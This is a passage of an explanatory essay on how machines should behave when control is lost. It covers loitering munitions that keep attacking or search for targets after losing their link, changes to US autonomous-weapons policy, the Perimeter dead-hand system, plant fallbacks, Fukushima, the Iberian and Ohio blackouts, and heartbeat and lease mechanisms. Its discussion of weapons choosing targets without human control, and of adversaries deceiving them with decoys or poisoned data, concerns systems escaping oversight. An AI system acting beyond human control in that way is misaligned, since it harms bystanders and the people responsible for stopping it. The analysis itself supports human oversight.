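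Other weapons are also borderline cases. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, though operators generally piloted them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Tan, the drones could still correct their course without a radio signal and prioritise targets.

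### Searching for new targets

A weapon that finds its own targets needs no control link, so jamming the link has no effect on it. An early example is Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and attacks radar transmitters. Civilians seldom operate military radars, so homing in on radar signals rules out most wrong targets, although a radar may still be next to a hospital.

Identifying vehicles by camera is much harder, and the difficulty depends as much on the place as on the software. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of tanks and misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and five civilian trucks, it would select 19 tanks and most likely none of the trucks. In an area with five tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would select about five tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so two-thirds of its targets would be wrong. The same drone could therefore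 be tolerable on an empty stretch of front but indefensible on the edge of a city, and if it has lost both its link and its navigation, it may be unable to determine which it is over.

The evidence that armies already use such weapons is mixed. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine can examine wreckage, but it is also a party to the war. A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but STM, the Turkish manufacturer, disputes this. Tan's article covers both cases.

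In June 2026, a fully autonomous drone test in Ukraine became public. Reports of such tests need care because they usually come from people who build or buy the weapon, and "fully autonomous" could mean that the drone navigated alone, tracked a marked target alone, or decided what to attack. Without the list of permitted targets and the number of errors, a successful test shows that the drone can work but gives little indication of how often it would attack the wrong target.

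In July, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The missing link does not show who chose the target. A person might have entered the coordinates before launch, as with a slow cruise missile, or the drone might have locked on to something a person had marked, or it might have selected the target itself. Investigators can often tell from wreckage whether a drone carried a receiver, a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but they would need its stored data or code to establish what the software did in the last seconds. How the target was chosen matters for assigning blame, but in all three cases nobody could have stopped the drone once it was clear that civilians were in the way.

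An owner may also forbid a weapon to search even though it can. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to attack. If the software enforces that approval, an Altius that loses its link cannot attack. A requirement that exists only in the operating procedures gives no protection once the link is lost, because the operator can no longer control the drone.

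### What the American rules require

In the first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a chosen tank, but it could not then choose another target itself. Designers could still decide whether it would return, loiter or crash afterwards.

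The 2023 version lacks that sentence. The Department of Defense kept a more general requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar requirement, but only for time. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at CNAS, a Washington think tank.

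A drone might have orders to attack certain vehicles inside a square 10 kilometres on a side during the next two hours, and a jammer might cut its link after 20 minutes. If the drone then leaves the square or the two hours run out, it has to break off because it cannot get an operator's input. Under this requirement, the broken link alone is not a reason to stop during the remaining 100 minutes, as long as the drone stays inside the square.

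| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications | Must not engage targets that an operator had not already selected | No specific rule |
| Limits that force a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
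| Supervised weapons that defend a base without senior review | On or at the base | May be elsewhere, connected by a network |

It is debatable how much deleting the sentence changed. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link would therefore have an autonomous mode, and Scharre points out that the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode, except for some defensive and non-lethal weapons. His commentary covers only the changes he considered most significant and does not mention the deletion.

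But the 2012 sentence was a rule about design under a particular failure, while the definition concerns what people intend. A drone might lose its link and drift from the chosen tank to a similar vehicle beside it. Nobody intended that, so the drone is still semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 text, its designers would have broken an explicit rule. The 2023 text would class the event as a failure, which it defines to include the effects of jamming and degraded communications, and would require designers only to reduce the resulting unintended engagements to an acceptable level. The older rule was easier to test and harder to dispute, so dropping it seems a real loss.

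The 2012 directive required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted that the corresponding line in the 2023 directive omits those words. A defence official said at a briefing that the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy, because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". Elsewhere, the 2023 text still requires safeguards in proportion to what could happen if unauthorised parties interfered with a weapon.

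Having someone close enough to shut a weapon down may matter more than any of this wording. The 2012 directive exempted a supervised autonomous weapon from senior review only if it was on the crewed base or vehicle it was defending, so that somebody could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre explains that the 2023 version dropped this condition. The new version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided they fire at equipment and not people. A gun on a drone boat may therefore have nobody nearby to switch it off. If the link fails, the operator can't stop the gun either, and the directive has no separate rule for what it should do next.

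The directive also deals mainly with unintended attacks and excludes unarmed platforms, so it offers little guidance for a Fire Scout heading towards a capital city or an unarmed boat adrift in a shipping lane.

### The revision that was due in September

The revision of the directive that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due on 3 September, but there was still no public sign of it in early December. The Pentagon's other plans for autonomous weapons are moving faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new headquarters that will bring the military's drone efforts together and should begin operating by October 2027. The dates it reports cover guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not the directive. The 2023 wording therefore still seems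 to be in force, and nobody outside the government can know whether the revision will restore a rule on lost communications.

Whoever writes the new directive could cite the White House memorandum in support of either rule. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on, and an adversary could disable a drone that abandons its mission whenever it is jammed. But the same paragraph also requires AI systems to be controllable, and operators cannot control a drone they cannot reach.

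### Whether to keep fighting through jamming

The military case for letting a drone continue its attack after losing its link begins with the low price of jammers. If every drone holds fire when it loses its link, a cheap jammer protects whatever is next to it, and the enemy will put one on every vehicle. A drone that finishes its attack makes those jammers much less useful. A munition that abandons its dive may also come down on bystanders. Radio signals from the link help an enemy find and kill the pilots, so a drone that needs its link for less of the flight is safer for its crew.

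Another argument for autonomy is speed. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting manual warns that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the argument from speed concerns future systems.

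The first objection to letting a weapon choose for itself when control is lost is that an enemy can exploit it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that electronic warfare, poisoned data and inputs crafted to fool the software turn dependence on autonomy into a weakness that an opponent can target. An enemy who knows that a drone will choose for itself once it is alone can first jam the link, cutting off the pilot who might notice a trick, and then deceive the drone with a decoy tank beside a school or a false navigation signal that puts it over the wrong town.

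In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Department of Defense was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation intended to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of its bases and overflight rights in allied countries. If so, a single wrong strike could do more damage than losing many drones to jamming.

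Orders may also change because a truce begins or friendly troops reach the area first, and operators can't update a weapon that has lost its link. An army's own jammers can also cut off its drones. A drone programmed to treat every lost signal as an enemy attack would then fight hardest where its own side is most active.

Americans for Responsible Innovation itself argues that supervision breaks down under realistic conditions, because operators trust the machine too much and have too little time, and end up approving whatever it proposes. Supporters of continuing could reply that, if this is right, losing the link to such an operator usually makes little difference. But that is a poor reason to let the weapon continue, because it implies that the weapon was not under adequate control before the link broke.

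Most of the military benefits come from the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest and the human decision is only seconds old. The case for letting a drone finish an attack there seems good, provided that its lock is reliable and it breaks off if it loses the target. The case for letting it search for a target is much weaker, except against targets such as radars or in places with hardly any civilians. Both sides in Ukraine also avoid radio jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so the pilot keeps both the picture and the controls until impact. The fibre can snag or break and it limits the range to some tens of kilometres, but within that range it removes much of the reason for letting a drone choose its own target.

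### Perimeter, the fail-deadly extreme

In all the fallbacks described so far, a weapon that loses its controller can at most continue something that people had already started. In the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, losing the controller was one of the conditions for beginning an attack. The system was meant to guarantee a nuclear response even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders.

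According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet leadership could activate the system in advance during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the leaders and for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, detected by sensors that measured light, radiation and shocks in the ground. If both occurred, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version with no people in it, but Hoffman reports that they did not build it.

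Perimeter treated silence from the leaders as grounds for retaliation only if there had also been explosions and an earlier order, because a broken cable or failed transmitter could also cut the leaders off. Even then, the crew had to take the final step. Leaders who trusted the system had less reason to launch at the first radar warning, which might be false, because retaliation no longer depended on their surviving the next half hour. But they kept it secret, which removed most of its value as a deterrent, since an enemy who didn't know about it had no reason to fear it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

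## Choosing what a plant does when control is lost

Unlike a turret, a plant seldom has one action that makes everything in it safe. In a power cut, one valve may need to open, the valve next to it to close and a pump to keep running, so designers choose a fallback for each device separately.

### Valves, circuits and motors

Many control valves in chemical works run on compressed air. The air pushes a flexible disc against a spring, and if the air escapes, the spring shuts a fail-closed valve or opens a fail-open one. An electrically operated pilot valve usually admits the air and releases it when the current stops, so a power cut has the same effect as a burst air hose. Valves driven by electric motors generally have no spring, so when the power fails they stay where they are, even halfway through a movement.

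Shutdown circuits involve a similar choice. A de-energise-to-trip circuit works like the railway air brake, with current in place of air pressure. The plant trips (shuts itself down for protection) when a pressed stop button, a cut wire or a blown fuse interrupts the current. The drawback is that a loose terminal can halt production when there is no danger.

An energise-to-trip circuit acts only when current arrives. It suits equipment that would be dangerous if it acted by mistake, such as a fire system that floods a machinery room with carbon dioxide, which could suffocate anyone inside. It needs a backup battery and a way to detect broken wires.

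A motor-driven machine may keep moving after it loses power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, so the standard does not allow it for emergency stops. The drone boat that suddenly accelerated under tow off California had been in something like a category 2 stop.

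Suppose a heavy roller in a paper mill turns 600 times a minute. If it takes three minutes to coast to rest, slowing steadily, it makes another 900 turns. If its motor brakes it in 10 seconds, it makes only 50. This powered braking, a Category 1 stop, is better for a worker whose sleeve is caught, but it depends on working electronics and a power supply. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power even if the braking fails, and a spring-loaded brake that grips when the power goes off.

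### A reactor vessel in a power cut

The five-tonne batch described earlier gives off 200 kilowatts at 80 degrees and needs 10 megajoules to warm by one degree. Suppose that operators make it by feeding one ingredient slowly into another, that it becomes dangerous at 130 degrees, and that the unreacted ingredient already in the vessel could release another 600 megajoules. Without cooling, that would heat the batch by 60 degrees, to 140.

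The feed valve should fail closed, because each extra minute of feeding adds 12 megajoules of heat and raises the temperature by 1.2 degrees. The coolant valve should fail open. An open valve is useless if the water comes from an electric pump that has also stopped, so the designers might supply the water by gravity from a tank above the vessel.

The vent valve's fail position is harder to choose. Opening the valve keeps the pressure from bursting the vessel and sends vapour to a scrubber, which washes out poisonous gas. But if the scrubber's pump has lost power too, an open vent releases the gas over the neighbourhood. To prevent this, the designers could make the vent fail closed and rely on a bursting disc, a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure without power, with a closed tank behind it to catch what escapes.

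Now suppose somebody specifies a coolant valve that fails closed, perhaps to save water. When the power goes off, the feed valve shuts, as it should, but so does the coolant valve. If the reaction's speed doubles with every 10-degree rise and is proportional to the amount of ingredient left, the batch passes 130 degrees after about 16 minutes. The wrong valve works like the right one in normal production, so nobody would notice the mistake before the first power cut.

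Changing the chemistry can make this mistake less dangerous. A better catalyst might make the ingredient react sooner after it enters, leaving only 300 megajoules of heat still to be released at the same feed rate. The batch would then peak at 110 degrees even without coolant, if the feed stopped. If the feed valve failed open, about 17 more minutes of feeding would add the 200 megajoules needed to reach 130 degrees (ignoring the slight cooling from the cold feed).

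### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flows into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back to the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, such tanks hold enough water for about eight hours, after which somebody has to refill them.

A broken condenser pipe could release radioactive steam, so the designers included a circuit to detect breaks and close the valves. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, explains that current flowed through this circuit in normal operation. A pipe break interrupted the current, which caused a second circuit to run the valve motors and close every open valve. A dead battery also interrupted the current, so it had the same effect.

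The circuit needed no power to signal a break, but the valves needed power throughout the 20 to 30 seconds they took to close. Each condenser had two valves inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) that ran on alternating current, and two outside it that ran on direct current. Each valve's final position therefore depended on the order in which seawater reached the electrical panels. A valve would not move if its motor lost power before the detection circuit did, and would stop partway if the motor lost power a few seconds afterwards.

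On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the station's outside power at about 14:47. The reactor shut down, and both condensers started automatically at 14:52. The crew stopped them at 15:03, then turned one of them, system A, on and off with a single valve in its return line. The tsunami knocked out the unit's remaining alternating current at about 15:37 and its direct current soon afterwards.

The indicator lamps went out, and the crew could not remember whether the return valve had last been open or closed. Neither the crew nor the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, realised that the loss of power could have closed the other valves, and Yoshida hoped the condenser was still cooling the reactor. The emergency procedures did not help because they relied on working instruments.

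At 16:42 a water gauge became readable again and showed the level in the reactor falling by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes. At 17:15 engineers at the site calculated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. The government inquiry concluded that they could have inferred from this that the condenser was not cooling properly, but they were handling a large amount of information from six reactors. The crew opened system A's two outside valves at 18:18 for about seven minutes, and again at about 21:30. This probably did little good, since the system A tank was still 65% full that October, compared with the normal 80%, although nobody had refilled it.

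Investigators agree that the condensers did little or no cooling after the tsunami, but they disagree about why. SCJ (2017), a report by the Science Council of Japan, estimates that the valves were almost completely closed. The best evidence that the automatic closing worked is that investigators found an outside valve on system B fully closed, although no operator had closed it. The inside valves could have closed only if alternating current outlasted the direct current in the detection circuit, and a commission set up by Japan's parliament saw no way for that to happen. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), found that it was possible but could not confirm it, because nobody knows exactly when each panel failed. It also could not determine the position of system A's inside valves, which were the ones that mattered when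 the crew tried to restart that system. TEPCO, the plant's owner, has also listed for study the possibility that hydrogen gas in the condenser reduced its ability to remove heat.

The investigators also disagree about why the crew stopped both condensers at 15:03. TEPCO said the reactor was cooling faster than the 55 degrees an hour its manual allowed. Operators told the parliamentary commission they were checking for leaks. The Nuclear Regulation Authority asked for records of their testimony, but the National Diet Library refused to release them.

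The automatic closing may deserve less blame than it gets, because the pressure readings suggest that the crew had closed the return valve just before the power failed. System A would then have been idle even if no other valve had moved. But that valve was outside the containment, and if it had been the only one closed, the crew would have had only one valve to open. The closing signal also affected two valves that nobody could reach. A better circuit would distinguish a surge in flow from a dead battery and leave the valves as they were if only the battery had failed. The plant would then have no automatic protection if a pipe broke while the detector was without power, but that seems a reasonable risk when the condenser may be the only cooling left.

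### When each trip causes the next

A trip that protects one machine can endanger the system around it. On 28 April 2025, a series of such trips left about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal without electricity.

The trips spread because of reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. When a power station that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for its neighbours, both because the absorption stops and because the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded.

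In the half hour before the blackout, the grid's voltage, frequency and power flows began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which also raised the voltage. Large Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell by about 500 megawatts within 48 seconds, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout*.

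All rows of the table but the last follow the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the final investigation by ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association. The last row comes from Bialek.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants near Granada disconnect | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
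| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now disconnected | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | Total blackout |

The three groups of trips removed 2,010 megawatts in about 21 seconds. The first began when a relay detected high voltage at a transformer near Granada and disconnected the transformer. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage elsewhere.

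Whether one trip leads to others depends on how much it raises the voltage and how close the neighbouring plants are to their limits. Suppose ten plants trip at 421, 422 and so on up to 430 kilovolts, and the voltage reaches 421. If each trip adds half a kilovolt, the voltage rises to 421.5 and no other plant trips. If each trip adds two kilovolts, the voltage rises to 423 and two more plants trip. Their loss raises it to 427, which trips another four, and the remaining three follow.

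Some of the Spanish plants disconnected earlier than they should have. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that investigators found some relays set below the required voltage limits and others that tripped instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. The investigators could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928-megawatt group, so it is unclear how much of the cascade these settings explain. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same voltage.

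The grid's last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls. A falling frequency normally means too little generation, so reducing demand helps. Here the shedding worked as designed, but it also disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Bialek notes that blocking the shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

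UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that even much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, which wind and solar plants mostly do not provide. Portugal, by comparison, required all but the smallest wind and solar plants to help control the voltage, and none of its generators tripped until the Spanish cascade was well under way.

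Plants need overvoltage trips because high voltage destroys equipment, so the solution is to coordinate them. Plants can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, and relays can be set to trip as late as is safe for the equipment. Spain had large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand, which was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Operators could also check in advance which trips would set off others. Albustami and Taha built a method for this and tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. The method flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays took to act. Using it on a real grid would require accurate data on relay settings, and those settings were part of the problem in Spain.

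A plant owner who sets a relay too high may have to pay for a burnt transformer, while other people bear most of the losses from a blackout. Owners therefore have a reason to set their plants to trip early unless somebody checks the settings. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened cases against the grid operator and several power companies. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the CNMC had calculated the first fines and was preparing to send them to companies with minor infringements.

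### Shutting down, slowing down or holding still

Full shutdown suits a gas-fired furnace. If the flame detector or control computer fails, unburned gas may collect and explode. Closing the gas valve removes that danger within seconds, and the furnace then cools harmlessly. If a measurement gets worse after a shutdown, as the grid voltage did in Spain, shutting down was probably the wrong choice. Designers also have to check measurements outside the machine, because a shutdown can make the machine safe while conditions around it get worse, as happened with the plants near Granada.

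An aluminium smelter is better suited to reduced operation. Its cells hold molten metal that solidifies after several hours without power, and clearing them can take months. If the main controller fails, a simple backup can maintain enough current to keep the metal liquid. Running a plant by hand after a cyberattack is also reduced operation. Reduced operation has failed if the plant keeps drifting towards a limit, for example if the cells keep cooling, because it then only postpones the shutdown.

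Holding the last setting works for slow, steady processes such as filling a town's water tower, but it would be reckless for the reactor's coolant valve. Suppose a 1,000-cubic-metre tower is half full, its inlet valve stays fixed at 100 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses between 60 and 140. The volume of water then changes by at most 40 cubic metres an hour, so staff have at least 12 hours before the tower overflows or runs dry.

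If a measurement keeps moving in one direction while a plant holds its last setting, that is a sign that holding was a mistake. For example, operators had switched the direct-current link between Spain and France to constant power to help calm the oscillations, so it went on exporting electricity while Spain was losing its generators. They had chosen that setting deliberately, but a link that had lost its controller and held its last setting would have done the same.

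### Starting again

Restarting a plant can be dangerous. If a power cut stops the stirrer in a chemical reactor, the ingredients may settle into layers that hardly react. If the stirrer then starts by itself when the power returns, it mixes them within seconds, and the heat they release can overwhelm the cooling. IEC 60204-1 requires designers to prevent machines from restarting by themselves where that could be dangerous. After a power cut, operators should check the temperature and composition of the batch before stirring it, and sometimes they should cool it further or add a chemical that stops the reaction.

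Shutdown circuits often stay tripped until somebody resets them, for the same reason. At Fukushima, once the detection circuit had ordered the condenser valves to close, they could not reopen automatically until an operator pressed a reset button in the control room. This design is sensible after a real pipe break, but it only works if the crew knows the circuit has acted.

Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. A few can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these stations to power a small area, then connect it to others. Supply and demand are hard to match early in this process. For example, 10,000 refrigerators that use 100 watts each and normally run a third of the time draw about 330 kilowatts in total. After a long blackout they have all warmed up, so they start together and draw one megawatt.

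In Spain, black-start attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power from neighbouring areas. Phones failed at generating companies and nobody could control some solar plants, which contributed to the delay. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00.

Too little demand can also disrupt generators during a restart. According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the CNMC found that earlier tests had only checked whether generators could start without supplying any customers. During the real restoration, some generators vibrated or shut down because the first loads that operators connected were too small. The European investigators recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and phones and data links that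 work for 24 hours without the public network.

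## Detecting a missing or contradictory controller

A machine can start its fallback behaviour only after it detects a problem with its controller. It cannot check directly on a distant person or computer, so designers rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a regular signal keeps arriving or whether a command makes physical sense. No single kind of evidence reveals every failure, so most machines need more than one kind.

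### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a regular signal that lets a machine detect, when the signal stops, that its controller may be gone. Many small drones use a message format called MAVLink. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, components on a radio link typically send a heartbeat once a second and treat each other as disconnected after missing four or five. This method detects a crashed computer, a dead battery or a cut cable.

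A heartbeat can fail to reveal a frozen controller, because the part of the software that sends it may keep running after the rest has stopped. *Heartbeat Watchdog*, from the documentation for the drone-control library MAVSDK, describes this problem. By default, the library keeps sending heartbeats even if the program using it has hung, so the drone cannot distinguish a working ground station from a stuck one.

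A watchdog is a timer that resets or stops a computer unless the computer keeps restarting the timer. MAVSDK offers a variant that stops the heartbeats instead. If the main program fails to restart the timer for two seconds, or longer if the developer chooses, the heartbeats stop and the drone can begin its fallback. According to the documentation, developers should not restart the timer from a separate routine that would keep running while the main program was stuck. The delays add up, so with a two-second watchdog and a drone that waits for five missed heartbeats, up to seven seconds can pass between the program hanging and the drone responding.

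A watchdog cannot detect a program that runs on schedule but produces wrong results, as the reactor computer's does when its thermometer has slipped out of the liquid. Resetting the computer may not help if the same input crashes the program every time. The watchdog will then restart it indefinitely unless the designers limit the number of attempts.

Neither device shows whether anyone is at the console. Some railways make drivers press a pedal or button every minute or so to keep the brakes off, but a drowsy driver can press it out of habit.

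### How many missed signals to allow

Suppose a ground vehicle travels at 15 metres a second, its controller sends it one heartbeat signal a second, and its radio loses 10% of these signals at random. If the vehicle stops after three missed signals in a row, a false stop occurs when one signal arrives and the next three do not. The chance of this sequence starting in any given second is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0009, which gives about 3.2 false stops an hour. Waiting for a fourth missed signal makes false stops ten times rarer, but the vehicle travels another 15 metres before it responds to a real loss of contact.

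| Missed signals before stopping | False stops if losses are random | False stops if losses come in runs | Distance covered before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 an hour | 46 an hour | 45 m |
| 5 | One in 31 hours | 29 an hour | 75 m |
| 7 | One in 3,100 hours | 19 an hour | 105 m |

Seven looks like an excellent choice in the second column because that column assumes that losing one signal does not make losing the next more likely. Jamming and driving behind a hill both remove signals in runs. In the third column, the radio still loses 10% of signals overall, but after each lost signal there is an 80% chance of losing the next. The vehicle then has 72 interruptions an hour, lasting five signals on average, and about a quarter last seven or more. To return to roughly one false stop in 30 hours, it would have to wait for 36 missed signals, and would travel 540 metres in that time.

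These stops may not all be false, since the operator could not reach the vehicle during the interruption. A jammer that stays on for ten minutes will outlast any sensible timeout, so the result depends on the fallback rather than the detector.

Designers should therefore measure how long interruptions last on the real radio in realistic terrain, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length. They can also make the vehicle respond in stages. If it slows to 5 metres a second after three missed signals and stops after seven, it covers about 65 metres instead of 105 (ignoring the time it takes to slow down). Slowing unnecessarily three times an hour is only a nuisance. Before an irreversible step such as scuttling a boat, a longer wait and a second kind of evidence would be justified.

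### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. For most of the two hours before it spread, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, did not know that their alarms were not working. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes what happened in their control room.

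The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until its memory buffers overflowed. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the failure to a fault in software built from four million lines of code. The rest of the system still collected accurate measurements and could control the grid. The operators could have checked the lines by going through their screens one by one, but they took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

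At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system moved the server's programs to a backup, as designed. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the charts.

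Each server paged the company's IT staff when it failed, but the IT staff did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen.

At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned a FirstEnergy operator about a line that had disconnected and reconnected, but the operator dismissed the report, which did not match FirstEnergy's screens. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. An operator first told the IT staff about the loss of alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. One operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about this, but the investigators could not establish when the operator wrote it. The staff considered a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was precarious and they would have had even less information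 while the system was down. The blackout began to spread at about 16:06.

Without adequate alarms, the operators lost more than an hour in which they could have asked for help or reduced the load on the remaining lines. The inquiry also blamed untrimmed trees, poor planning and poor communication.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that independent experts test and certify such control systems every year. It also recommended that companies monitor the health of their computers, prepare procedures for when that health is unknown, and make sure IT staff warn operators about faults. NERC, which regulates the reliability of North American grids, later set a more specific rule. Its standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats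 and watchdogs as examples and adds that the monitor must keep working if the alarm processor stalls.

A simple heartbeat might not have caught the stall in Ohio, since the diagnostics at 15:08 showed that the process was running. A stronger test would feed an artificial fault into the system every minute and check that an alarm reached the console. It would have revealed the stall within about a minute, though it would miss a broken sensor on a distant line.

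### Authority that expires

The operators in Ohio took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Designers can prevent a machine from doing the same by giving it authority that expires unless someone renews it. For example, a turret's permission to fire might last 30 seconds. If the console freezes, a jammer blocks the radio or a missile destroys the headquarters, the permission lapses within 30 seconds without the turret having to determine the cause.

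Expiry cannot detect an operator who renews without looking, or a console program that renews automatically with nobody in the room. Also, if the permission carries an expiry time and the turret's clock is a minute slow, the turret can fire for an extra minute. In a safer design, the turret sends a new random number with each request, and the console returns that number with its permission. The turret counts the 30 seconds from when it sent the number, so a delayed reply shortens the permission instead of extending it.

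Lease renewal can fail on a large scale. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business on 19 and 20 October 2025. Management programs held a lease on each physical server and had to renew it through a database every few minutes. When the database became unreachable for more than two and a half hours, leases across the region began to expire. After it recovered, the programs had so many leases to re-establish that their attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers, who had no procedure for this, limited the incoming work, restarted some of the programs, and had all the leases back three hours after the database recovered.

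A commander with many drones could have the same problem. If each of 1,000 drones needs a new permission every 60 seconds and the control station can issue only 10 a second, at most 600 drones can hold a valid permission at once.

Customers' programs already running on Amazon's servers kept running, because a server without a lease lost only the ability to make changes, such as starting a new program. Turrets and reactors need the same distinction between actions that require a current lease and functions that continue without one. Permission to fire a turret or feed fresh ingredients into a reactor should lapse unless renewed, but cooling should never depend on a renewal.

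### Plausibility checks and Ariane 5

A plausibility check compares a command or measurement with what is permitted or physically possible. A turret can reject an order to aim outside its arc. A reactor computer can reject a reading that falls by 30 degrees in a second, because its five tonnes of liquid cannot cool that fast. But the check misses any wrong value within the limits, such as a bearing inside the arc that points at a friendly patrol. It can also reject correct values if the machine has changed since someone set the limits.

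The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other failed.

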